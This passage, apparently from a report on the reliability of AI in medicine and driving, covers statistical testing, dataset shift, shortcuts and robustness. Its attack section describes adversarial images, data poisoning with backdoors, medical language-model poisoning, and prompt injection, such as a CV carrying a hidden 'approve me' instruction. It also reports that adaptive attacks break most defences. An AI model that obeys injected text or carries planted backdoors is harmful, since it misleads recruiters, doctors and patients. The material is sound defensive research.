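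### How many failures it takes to see a change

Even with perfect records, a change in the number of deaths could be due to chance. Suppose a system is used equally in two years and causes four deaths in the first and two in the second. If the risk had not changed, six deaths would still be split at least this unevenly 69% of the time.

To plan a fair comparison, a statistician chooses how often to accept each kind of mistake. A common choice is a 5% chance of announcing a change when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With equal use in both periods and independent failures, and with r for the new rate divided by the old one, the number of failures needed in the first period is about

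(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and 80%. If the rate halves, r is 0.5, and the formula gives about 47 failures in the first period and 24 in the second. The difference between these counts is about 2.8 times its typical random variation, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 in the first bracket.

For cars, the table below converts failures into miles. It assumes that the first-period rate is one death, or 190 reported crashes, per 100 million miles, close to the rates for American drivers in 2013:

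| Fall in the failure rate | Failures, first and second period | Miles in each period, counting deaths | Miles in each period, counting crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 47 and 24 | 4.7 billion | 25 million |
| A fifth | 353 and 283 | 35 billion | 186 million |
| A tenth | 1,491 and 1,342 | 149 billion | 785 million |

A fleet that drove 100 million miles a year would need 94 years to show that its death rate had halved. Comparing a car with its own past is harder than comparing it with human drivers, because the car's past and present death rates are both uncertain, while statisticians know the human rate fairly precisely from the many miles people drive. Counting crashes gives an answer far sooner, but, as in Bishop's proposal, crashes and deaths may not fall together.

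### Reliability growth models

Software engineers have long tracked improvement with reliability growth models, the fitted curves that Butler and Finelli found impractical for aviation's very low failure rates. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, describe the traditional kind, in which failures arrive at random but their average rate changes over time. In a simple version, a program starts with a faults, and programmers remove each one when it first causes a failure. The expected number of faults found after t hours of testing is then

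m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

where b is the rate at which any one remaining fault shows itself. With 100 faults and b equal to 0.01 per hour, testers should find about 63 faults in the first 100 hours and 95 in the first 300. The failure rate falls from one an hour at the start to one every 20 hours, and the curve helps engineers decide when further testing is no longer worth its cost.

Learned systems do not fit such a curve well, because the model assumes that a single program is used in one way and that repairs work. Retraining may correct some errors and introduce others, so failures of the old and new versions may not belong on the same curve. Mishra and colleagues describe AI systems as "better than new" when repaired, since developers intend each release to outperform the last, but that intention is not evidence that each release actually improves.

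Tasks and users change as well. People who find that a system handles simple requests may start giving it harder ones, which raises the failure rate. They may also learn which requests it gets wrong and stop making them, which lowers the rate without improving the system. Even an unmodified model can get worse. Mishra and colleagues give the example of software that classifies the mood of social media posts and makes more mistakes as slang changes.

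Some newer models relax the old assumptions. One that Mishra and colleagues cite adds a constant failure rate, for errors that developers cannot remove, to a rate that falls with repairs. Researchers have also fitted growth models to California's records of disengagements. A falling curve would show that disengagements became rarer, but one would also need to know whether companies had changed their routes or their instructions to safety drivers before attributing the fall to better software.

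### Systems that leave the record

A system stops failing when its operator withdraws it from use. On 9 November 2026 the Japanese city of Toyooka began a trial of autonomous buses, and one of them hit a stone wall the same day while avoiding an oncoming vehicle. Nobody was hurt, and according to the AI Incident Database the city suspended the service until it could confirm that the buses were safe. While the suspension lasts, the service adds no miles or crashes to any statistics.

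Withdrawing a poor product can make a whole field appear to improve. Suppose hospitals use ten alarm systems equally often. Nine of them miss 10 sick patients in every 1,000, and the tenth misses 110, so the average is 20. If the hospitals drop the tenth, the average falls to 10 the following year, even though no system has improved. Patients do benefit, but the gain comes from choosing between products and happens only once.

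The opposite error arises when a researcher studies only the systems still in use. She might find nine that have always missed 10 patients in 1,000 and conclude that hospitals never had a worse one. She will then expect too much of the next ten products, some of which may perform badly, as some withdrawn systems did. To avoid this error, she needs records of how much every system was used and how often it failed, from the day it entered service to the day it left, including medical devices recalled by their makers.

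## Why do systems that pass their tests fail in ordinary use?

Before releasing a learned system, developers usually test it on examples they set aside while building it. This shows whether the system has learned something general or only memorised its training examples. It does not show whether the data resemble the people and conditions the system will meet, because the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. If a hospital's records omit people who could not afford to come, the test omits them too. A system can therefore get an excellent test result and still do badly in use.

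### Large data sets that misrepresent the population

Many people expect a very large data set to make up for being unrepresentative. An agency once asked the statistician Xiao-Li Meng whether it should trust a survey of 5% of a population or administrative records covering 80% of it. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, answers with a formula for the error in an average, such as the share of voters who support a candidate:

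error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the data, and σ, the standard deviation, measures how much people differ from one another. ρ, which Meng calls the "data defect correlation", is the correlation between a person's value and whether the data include that person. If a candidate's supporters are exactly as likely to answer as everyone else, ρ is zero. The formula is exact whenever the recorded answers are true.

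To see how much such data are worth, one can ask how large a random sample would have the same typical error. In a random sample of m people from a large population, the average squared error is about σ² ÷ m. Setting this equal to the square of the error above, σ cancels out, which leaves an "effective sample size" of about

m = [f ÷ (1 − f)] ÷ ρ²

Suppose that 1% of eligible American voters, about 2.3 million people, state their preference and that ρ is 0.005. Then f ÷ (1 − f) is about 0.0101 and ρ² is 0.000025. Dividing the first by the second gives about 400, so the data are about as informative as a random sample of 400 people.

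A very small difference in response rates can produce a correlation of 0.005. If half of all voters support the candidate, it arises when 1.05% of supporters and 0.95% of other voters respond. The data will then put support at 52.5%, 2.5 percentage points too high. But the usual margin of error, which assumes a random sample, is only about 0.06 points either way. Meng estimated a correlation of about this size in a large survey before the 2016 presidential election. Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their preference in that survey.

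Collecting more data from the same source helps less than one would hope. If the correlation, ρ, is 0.05, data on half of all eligible voters, or 115 million people, are worth only about 400 random responses. To calculate ρ, an analyst has to compare the data with an outside record, because the data contain nothing about the people who are missing.

COVID-19 vaccination provided one, because American health authorities counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three online surveys with the official count of adults who had received a first dose:

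| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 percentage points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 percentage points |

The smallest survey, run by Ipsos, was the most accurate, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 waves out of 11. Ipsos recruits its panel by post from a random sample of addresses and supplies tablets and internet access to members who have none at home. The Facebook survey reached only active Facebook users. Bradley and colleagues calculated that its 250,000 weekly responses in April 2021 were only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Its operators corrected the results for age, gender and state but not for education or race, and people without a college degree were underrepresented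 by nearly 20 percentage points. But the Census survey corrected for both education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points.

*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a similar result for India. From May to September 2021, the Facebook survey typically had 25,000 responses and an average error of 37%, while a designed survey of about 2,700 people had an average error of 14%.

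In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the American Facebook survey, replied to an early draft of the American study. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but say they designed it to detect trends and local outbreaks. Bias cancels out in comparisons between states if it is the same everywhere, and in comparisons between weeks if it stays constant. They calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people in late March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer, to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did. These samples are far larger than Meng's formula implies, but far smaller than 250,000.

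This is a good defence of the rankings, though it also shows that an effective sample size is valid for only one purpose. It is a weaker defence of the vaccination trends, because the survey's overestimate grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how quickly people were getting vaccinated.

Meng's formula concerns averages, and he leaves predictions about individuals to later work. But an error in an average can carry over to individual risk scores. Logistic regression, a very common way to build these scores, makes the average predicted risk in the training data equal to the share of people there who had the outcome. If that share is higher than in the population, the score will tend to overstate the risk for everyone, unless the factors in the score account for who is missing from the data. Testing the score on examples from the same data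 will not reveal this error, which would remain even with a million more records from the same source.

### Conditions that change after training

Data can stop representing the world well after developers collect them. Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, used searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with a flu-like illness. Its developers compared 50 million common searches with official reports for 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best. They had only 1,152 data points to match, so some searches were bound to fit by chance, or because they also became more common in winter. The developers had to remove searches about high-school basketball by hand.

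Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared Google Flu Trends' estimates with ten seasons of official data. The estimates accounted for 91% of the weekly variation in the national figures for the years the developers had used to fit the model, but 64% in later use. For New York, the share fell from 89% to 3%.

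Flu Trends failed worst in the spring of 2009, when a new flu virus caused a pandemic. It detected only about 3% of the extra illness in the official national data. Its model was based on ordinary winter flu, but the pandemic began in spring and affected different age groups. Olson and colleagues suggest that these differences, along with changes in how people searched, may explain the errors.

Google revised the model that autumn, using data from the pandemic's first 20 weeks. In the winter of 2012–13, the new version overestimated the extra illness by a factor of 2.7. It also put the start of the season eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late. Its estimates still accounted for 90% of the weekly variation that season because they rose and fell roughly when the official figures did, but this high correlation would not have helped a hospital that needed to know how many beds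 to prepare.

Google had also changed the searches themselves. In 2011 it began suggesting further search terms, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or a cough. These changes may well have helped users, but the model relied on a given share of flu searches always meaning the same amount of flu. By then, a simple projection from official reports three weeks old was more accurate than the model, though a forecast that combined the model's estimates with those reports was more accurate than either alone. According to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

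Models also get worse without a shock such as a pandemic. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied how models lose quality in the time after their last training, which they call "ageing". They tested four standard types of model on data from hospital operations, transport, finance and weather, and quality declined over time in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and data set. Some models got worse gradually, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. Two models trained on the same data could also age differently, so monitoring the data alone is not enough to tell when a model needs retraining.

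The 91% figure is for models that nobody maintained. A careful operator would retrain them, but would first have to notice that something is wrong, which is difficult when the outcome becomes known months later or not at all.

Sensors can change, as can the world they measure. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) reviews 27 studies of learned software in machines such as vehicles and industrial equipment. In one, a simulation of hydraulic equipment, gradual sensor drift reduced the share of faults the software detected from 91% to 78%. Engineers often watch for such problems by comparing incoming data with the training data. But if a faulty sensor also supplied the training data, the two will match and the monitor will raise no alarm. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that such early faults in data collection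 can become part of the baseline and remain hard to detect in use. None of the 27 studies followed data through a system's whole life.

### Predictions that change the data

Acting on a system's predictions can change the data that developers later use to retrain it. Suppose 1,000 hospital patients show a certain pattern of vital signs, and 200 of them would become dangerously ill without treatment. An alarm identifies the pattern, nurses treat all 1,000, and only 50 become dangerously ill. An alarm retrained on these records will estimate the risk at 5%, not 20%. If it sounds only for risks above 10%, it will no longer sound for patients with this pattern, and about 200 of the next 1,000 will become dangerously ill.

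The records also make the original alarm look less accurate than it was. Only 50 of its 1,000 warnings came before a serious illness, so a reviewer might conclude that 95% were false, even though the alarm protected 150 people.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in the records because doctors knew asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that followed the model would have withheld the treatment that kept them alive. Testing the model on more of the same records would have confirmed the rule. The researchers found it only because this model consisted of rules that a person could read.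 They had also trained neural networks, which predicted deaths more accurately, but decided not to use them on patients because they could not see what else the networks had learned.

Feedback can exaggerate a risk as well as hide it. If software rates a district as dangerous and police patrol it more, they will record more offences there, which may raise the rating the next time developers train the software. Developers can correct for some of this if they have a record of what people did in response to each prediction. The most reliable way to learn the risk without treatment would be to withhold the alarm from some patients at random, but few hospitals could justify that once they had good reason to think the alarm saves lives.

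### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, looked for shortcuts in neural networks that read chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

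About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network trained on both could therefore greatly improve its predictions by identifying where an image came from. Networks identified the institution more than 99.9% of the time, using details such as the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of an image.

Researchers often score a diagnostic system by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia using images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. In the combined data, about nine in ten of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the others came from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking patients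 by institution alone therefore scored 0.86. The network scored 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions, but 0.82 on images from Indiana.

Indiana's images could have been harder to read. To separate the two explanations, the researchers built training sets that differed only in the gap between the two training institutions' pneumonia rates. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on Indiana's images as on images from the training institutions. When one institution's rate was ten times the other's, the network scored higher on images from those institutions but not on Indiana's. This is strong evidence that the network was using the institution as a clue to pneumonia.

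Flu Trends failed because the world changed, but this network was flawed from the start, and the flaw raised its score on the standard test. External validation, which means testing a model on people or places that played no part in building it, can expose this kind of shortcut. Hospitals learned how much such testing matters when independent researchers tested the Epic sepsis model, a commercial alarm. But testing at one outside hospital may not be enough, because that hospital may use the same equipment as the original one or treat its sickest patients the same way.

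### The wrong target

A model can also predict accurately and still do harm, if what it predicts is not what people need to know. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found this in a widely used American health-care algorithm (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019). Hospitals used it to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically became candidates.

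The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital, and compared the health of patients with the same score. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify for automatic selection. At the threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The algorithm did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. The difference arose because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less access to care, and hospitals spent less on them. A developer who checked the predictions against actual costs would have found nothing wrong. Better cost data would not have helped, because the algorithm would still have been predicting costs instead of how sick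 patients were.

A simulation estimated the size of the effect by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the threshold were equally ill in both groups. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained new models on the same data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The company that made the algorithm found the same bias in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

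A count of chronic conditions is an imperfect target too, because it includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count will understate how ill they are, and the original bias may have been larger than it appears from these figures. Developers often choose a convenient target because they can't directly measure the outcome they care about. Police data are also incomplete, because they leave out assaults that victims don't report.

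### Has robustness improved?

The cases above come mostly from older or simpler models, so newer ones might cope better. But robustness is hard to compare over time. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) describes it as relative and a matter of degree. A change in conditions may make the task harder for any system, as fog does for every driver, so a drop in performance does not by itself show that a system is fragile. The paper does not cover changes that an adversary designs to make a system fail.

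In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) retested image-recognition models built to classify photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection that researchers had used to measure progress for most of the decade. They collected new photographs from the same website as the originals and followed the original selection procedure as closely as they could. People could barely tell the new photographs from the old ones, but every model did worse on them, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points. The models that had done best on the old test generally did best on the new one, so the earlier progress was real.

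Much of this drop probably occurred because the new photographs were slightly harder than the originals. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced the difference to a statistical error in how the procedure matched the difficulty of the two sets. Correcting for this error left only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained.

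A fairer comparison takes two models that do equally well under familiar conditions and tests them under unfamiliar ones. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) did this in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, which introduced OpenAI's CLIP. They had trained CLIP on 400 million images with captions from the internet, and they compared it with a conventional network trained on ImageNet:

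| Test images | Conventional network, % correct | CLIP, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's original test | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Recht and colleagues' new photographs | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| Sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| Household objects in unusual positions | 32.6 | 72.3 |

This large improvement suggested that training on vast and varied data might solve much of the problem. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They separated a huge collection of internet images into photographs and renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and trained CLIP models on one kind at a time. They found that much of CLIP's success with drawings came from having seen drawings during training, whereas sketches were unfamiliar to the conventional network.

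For many users this distinction hardly matters, because a system trained on more kinds of images will encounter fewer unfamiliar ones and so is more dependable. But the improvement is limited to what the training data cover, and the internet has few pictures of, say, a pedestrian lying in an unlit road.

The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten large models trained on images of human tissue to serve as a basis for diagnostic tools. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves a recognisable signature on the images. All ten models strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. Biological features, such as the type of cancer, outweighed this signature in only one model, and only slightly. A diagnostic tool built on such a model could,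 but would not necessarily, use the signature, much as the pneumonia networks seven years earlier used which hospital an image came from.

Averages can also hide failures. Researchers have often found that models more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on unfamiliar data, and some have taken this as a sign that shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for exceptions and found groups of examples, sometimes making up more than half of a test set, on which the models that did better on familiar data did worse. A hospital that chose the model with the best average could therefore be choosing the worst one for some of its patients. Because the researchers went looking for such groups, their results show that these failures exist but don't measure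 how often a typical user would meet one.

Image models have become considerably more robust to natural changes on public tests since 2019, mainly because their training data have become broader. There is much less evidence that models have improved at handling conditions their training data do not cover, and size alone has not removed shortcuts in the tissue models.

Engineers can also design a system to respond to unfamiliar conditions, for example by making a car slow down when snow covers the road. But the system must first detect that conditions have changed, which neural networks often fail to do. Gopinath and colleagues cite studies in which classifiers assigned high confidence to inputs unlike anything in their training data, and Jensen and colleagues warn of performance "cliffs", where a system that has worked well fails with little warning. Engineers can instead let the system keep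 learning in use. It may then adapt to new conditions, but it will also learn from data that its own decisions have shaped.

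## Can someone make these systems fail on purpose?

In ordinary use, how often a system fails depends on which inputs happen to come along, but an attacker can choose inputs that make it fail. If an image classifier fails on one image in a million, and a hospital runs a million images through it each year, it will make about one error a year. But an attacker who has a copy of the classifier and can try 1,000 images a second should find a failure in about 17 minutes, even if he picks the images at random. He can then submit that image as often as he likes, and the classifier will fail every time.

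The rule of three doesn't apply to deliberate attacks, because an attacker's trials are neither independent nor equally likely to fail. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an adversary can often reduce a system with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing. The paper therefore treats adversarial robustness as a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance".

### Altered inputs, corrupted data and hidden instructions

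An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to cause an error. The alteration may be visible, like stickers on a stop sign, or too faint for a person to notice. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which changes will work. Without a copy, the attacker can train a substitute model and look for changes that cause errors in it. Those changes often cause errors in the real system too.

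In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples a system learns from, and so needs no access to the finished system. The attacker may plant false information about one subject, or a "backdoor", which is an error that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Tests that don't include the trigger will not reveal the backdoor.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a language model reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in his CV telling the model to approve him, and the model may follow that instruction.

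Attackers have long manipulated databases in a similar way, by typing commands into web forms. Programmers can prevent this completely, because database software can keep commands separate from data. A language model does not keep them separate. It predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, whether that came from the developer or a stranger. David C therefore thinks there may never be a complete fix.

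### How small changes add up

The simplest kind of image classifier multiplies each number in the image by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a positive score means "diseased", and an attacker may change each number by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, he increases the numbers with positive weights and decreases those with negative weights. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction, and it rises by

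ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. If each weight is 0.001 in size and ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, changing one number by ε moves the score by 0.00001. Changing every number by ε in the direction that raises the score moves it by 1.5, enough to turn a score of −1 ("healthy") into +0.5 ("diseased"). Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.004. Testing a classifier with random noise therefore reveals little about how well it would withstand an attack.

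Neural networks are more complicated, but many consist largely of parts that behave like this sum when the input changes only slightly. This is the usual explanation for adversarial examples, though researchers do not fully agree on it. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* mentions another, that training examples cover only a small part of the range of possible inputs.

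Small changes can add up much less in a risk score based on only 20 or 30 answers. Someone who wants to manipulate the score would probably have to give a false answer, which takes no mathematical skill.

### Attacks on medical systems

An early warning about medicine came from Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They built three classifiers modelled on leading published systems, to detect eye damage from diabetes, collapsed lungs and melanoma, a skin cancer. They then attacked each one with changes too faint to see, and with a visible patch covering part of the image. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly:

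| Images | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| Faint changes, attacker has the model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faint changes, attacker has a substitute | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Designed patch, attacker has the model | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Designed patch, attacker has a substitute | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Patch made from an ordinary medical image | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |

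The last row shows that merely covering part of the image did much less damage. When the attacker had access to the model and made faint changes, the classifiers were wrong every time with an average confidence of 100%, so a doctor who rechecked only the uncertain cases would have missed these errors.

These were the researchers' own models, not hospital products, and each substitute had the same design as its target. Finlayson and colleagues consider the matching designs realistic because most medical image classifiers are adapted from a few standard networks. An attacker needs access to the image file to make faint changes, but could instead stick a patch on the camera lens.

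They expected the main motive to be fraud. An insurer might pay for skin surgery only if a classifier confirms that it is necessary. A dishonest dermatologist could alter borderline images to get that confirmation, and even an expert would struggle to prove that anything was wrong. Submitting another patient's image would be riskier, because medical images can be as distinctive as fingerprints, and an altered image still matches the right patient.

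Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models, by inserting AI-written false medical information. PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises their 2025 paper. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. In a collection of 100 billion words, 0.001% would be a million words, or about ten novels.

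Standard medical tests for language models failed to identify the poisoned ones, probably because the tests cover medicine broadly, while an attacker can choose a few narrow subjects. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes a similar problem when an attacker can edit a finished model. Changing 1.1% of a model's weights was enough to plant false medical facts, while the model's performance on other medical tasks stayed about the same.

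Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's statements against a knowledge graph, a structured database of medical facts. This could catch false claims from any source, but only if the database covers the subject and is correct. Their experiment shows what poisoned text can do once it is in the training data, but not how easily an attacker could get it past a developer's filters.

### Are defences improving?

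The longest record of defences is for image classifiers. RobustBench, a public ranking that began in 2020, measures "robust accuracy", the share of images a model still classifies correctly under a standard set of attacks. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a 255-step scale, or about 3% of the range.

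An undefended model classified 95% of the unaltered photographs correctly, but none under attack. A model with a defence published in 2018 classified 44% correctly under attack, and by October 2020 the best figure was 66%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), an analysis of 186 defended models published up to 2024, reports 75% for the best model. Defences have improved, although progress has slowed. The best model still misclassifies a quarter of the photographs, even when the attacker is limited to these small changes.

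The 2020 ranking also showed that four published defences barely worked, with a robust accuracy below 2%. Even a good score may overstate how well a defence works, because developers can tune it to the standard attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore invites other researchers to submit attacks designed for a particular model.

Defences also make models less accurate on ordinary images. The most common method, adversarial training, adds attacked images to the training examples. Bunzel compared defended and undefended models of the same design and found that the defended ones were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the test. Few hospitals would accept a scan reader that lost 8 points, because it would make 800 more errors in every 10,000 scans in return for partial protection against attacks that might never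 come.

Language models are harder to defend than image classifiers, and it is harder to tell whether a defence works. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a decade of work has not solved even the simpler problem of defending image classifiers, and that the problems with language models are worse. The version for a 2026 conference is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. An attack on an image classifier has a clear aim and a limit on how much the image may change, but an attacker can send a language model any text, and people may disagree about whether the reply is harmful. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so researchers often can't repeat one another's tests.

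Some of these difficulties matter less in life-critical uses. People may disagree about whether an essay is harmful, but not about whether a hospital's assistant sent an unauthorised order. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the success of a prompt injection is often easy to measure, and that newer models generally seem harder to attack. But they think security against the strongest attack has barely improved.

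*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides strong evidence for this distinction. The researchers tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and "jailbreaks", in which users try to make a model break its own rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had generally tested with fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that put more emphasis on the user's real request let through as few as 1% of a standard list of attacks, but over 95% of the adapted ones.

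They also recruited more than 500 people to attack some of the defences. An automated search succeeded in 69% of one set of scenarios, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario in that set. Filters that screen text for attacks did little better than other defences. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and sometimes information that a real attacker might lack, such as a filter's confidence score. They wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources it would take. A defence that fails their test might still stop an amateur, but a hospital can't assume that only amateurs will attack it.

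### How much the lack of known attacks shows

A sceptic can reply that there are few documented attacks on life-critical systems in use, despite more than a decade of warnings. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples, but one respondent said the subject "looks futuristic". Finlayson and colleagues quote researchers who thought adversarial examples might prove "a curiosity with little practical impact" for driverless cars, because a moving car sees an object from many distances and angles. Someone who wants to cause a crash also has easier options, such as removing a stop sign.

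This is a reasonable argument against assuming that such attacks are common, because investigators would probably have noticed some of them if they were killing many people. It is much weaker evidence about whether the systems could withstand an attack, and the laboratory evidence is better for judging that.

Attacks may also go unrecognised. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that defenders struggle to tell whether a system is under attack or is handling unfamiliar input. A hospital that finds a misread scan will usually assume an ordinary error, especially if an attacker's changes to the image are invisible and nobody kept the original file.

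Attackers have been active where they stand to gain. Spammers have long altered their messages to get past filters. Some American doctors and hospitals choose combinations of billing codes that bring in more money, which Finlayson and colleagues suggest is arguably already an attack on payment algorithms. David C writes that people regularly report prompt injection attacks on systems that use generative AI. The reward for attacking a medical or driving system will grow as institutions delegate more decisions to it, so the fact that there have been few attacks so far is poor evidence that they will stay rare. Attacks on databases through web forms, first described in the 1990s, peaked only around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites.

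### Limiting the damage

Even if nobody can make the model secure, engineers can limit the damage from a successful attack. David C recommends using conventional software to restrict what the system can do, rather than only trying to keep malicious text away from the model. He favours a rule that while a model is processing someone's text, it should have no more permissions than that person. An assistant that reads emails from the public could then draft replies but not change prescriptions. Otherwise, anyone who could email the hospital might be able to change them.

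Conventional software can also enforce fixed limits. A drug pump could block any dose above a set maximum, whatever the model recommends. This reduces the possible harm, but an attacker might still cause an overdose in a patient who needs far less than the maximum.

Independent sensors make an attack harder because the attacker has to deceive several at once. A pattern that hides a parked lorry from a car's camera may not hide it from radar. Radar can't read a stop sign, but a map of sign locations could reveal that the camera has missed one. A second neural network examining the same image offers less protection. Nasr and colleagues note that attackers have fooled image classifiers and the detectors meant to protect them at the same time. The researchers found the same weakness in language models.

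Engineers can check inputs for tampering too. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a medical camera could store a "hash", a short code calculated from the image file, as soon as it takes a picture. Any later change to the file would produce a different code and so be detected. A patch on the lens would not be, because it would already be in the picture. Text filters can stop crude attacks, but blocking known phrases is of limited use because attackers can reword an instruction in many ways.

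Monitoring may catch an attack before it succeeds, since attackers often need several attempts. David C advises keeping detailed logs and investigating failed actions, such as an assistant repeatedly trying to open records it has no permission to read. He also advises buyers to be wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He suggests that a system may not be a good use for a language model if the remaining risk is too great for its security needs.

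## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers, and are they improving?

On city streets in mild weather, Waymo's driverless taxis crash much less often than the average human driver. Their crash rate has probably fallen since 2023, although the best independent study includes too few crashes to confirm it. Other companies publish too little about how far their cars drive for outsiders to calculate their crash rates.

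Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a Level 2 system, available in many ordinary cars, needs a driver who watches the road constantly. A Level 3 system lets the driver look away in some conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its operating conditions, such as a particular area and certain kinds of weather. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere, but none exists yet.

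Waymo's cars, which are at Level 4, have carried the public in Phoenix since 2020, and the company later added San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. "Driverless" means only that nobody is at the wheel, since a car can contact a remote employee for information when its software cannot interpret a situation. Waymo also chooses where its cars go. Its main cities get almost no snow, and the public could not ride on freeways until November 2025 (James, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*).

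### Counting comparable crashes

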